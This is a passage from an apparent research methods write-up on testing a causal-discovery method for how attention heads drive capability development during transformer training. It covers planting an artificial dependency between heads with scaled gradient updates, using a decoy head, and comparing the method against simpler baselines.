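Good predictions don't prove that each arrow is right, so the method also needs a test with a known answer. Simulated data would provide one, but a real network with an artificial dependency is closer to the intended use. Singh and colleagues' two-layer transformer is convenient because each run takes seven minutes on a laptop, so 500 runs take under three days.

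To plant an arrow from head A to head B in the same layer, the researcher can multiply every update to B's weights by

1 − κ + κs

where s, between 0 and 1, is how strongly A attends to the previous token. When κ is 0, B learns normally. When κ is 1, B cannot learn until A has begun to develop. The factor has to apply to the final update, since Adam would largely cancel a change in the gradient. Barez and colleagues describe a related technique, gradient routing, which restricts the parts of a network that can learn from chosen data.

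Heads in the same layer don't feed each other in the forward pass, so ablating A in a saved checkpoint doesn't change B's attention. Only an analysis of training could reveal the planted arrow from A to B. A third head, C, can serve as a decoy. Its updates follow the average course of s from earlier runs, so it develops at about the same time as B but does not respond when the researcher clamps A. The method should find the arrow from A to B and no comparable arrow from A to C. The heads also have some influence on each other through the shared loss, so the test is whether the arrow to B strengthens as κ increases.

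### Simple rivals

A complicated method is useful only if it predicts better than simple ones. One simple method ranks heads by their ablation effect in the last checkpoint before the capability appears. This ranking would miss components with overlapping functions. In the model that Xu trained to recall a code, three of the four relevant heads seemed nearly unimportant when ablated one at a time. In the two-weight model, the method ranks both weights equally, although clamping b causes three times as much delay as clamping the other weight.

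Another rival rule identifies drivers by the order in which components appear. Barez and colleagues describe masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, that developed attention to syntactic relations before a grammatical ability. Suppressing that attention delayed the ability, so the rule was correct in this case. But Xun found that probes could read some information almost perfectly long before it had any detectable effect on answers. It is also unclear whether the rule should favour the first component to develop, which is a in the two-weight model, or the last, which is b.

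The most demanding rival uses the same clamped runs but none of the measurements of components:

delay = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + ... + β₁₂c₁₂

Each c is 1 if the researcher clamped that head and 0 otherwise, and each β is the head's estimated contribution to the delay. The 60 combinations are enough to estimate all 12 contributions. A causal graph should predict delays better than this regression when heads compensate for each other, and it can also predict how clamping one head changes another. If it predicts new delays no better than the regression, the researcher can identify the drivers without the graph.

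Several results would count against causal discovery more directly:

- Shuffling the labels that show which heads were clamped leaves the predictions just as accurate.
- Two graphs, each fitted to five of the seeds, share no more arrows than chance would produce.
- The method misses the planted arrow even when κ is large enough to delay the capability clearly, or reports an equally strong arrow to the decoy.

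Clamping the six heads outside the shortlist could also delay the capability as much as clamping the shortlisted ones. That would indicate a problem with the choice of variables rather than the algorithm. Either the shortlist missed the important components, or the capability depends on changes spread too widely for any graph of 12 heads to describe.
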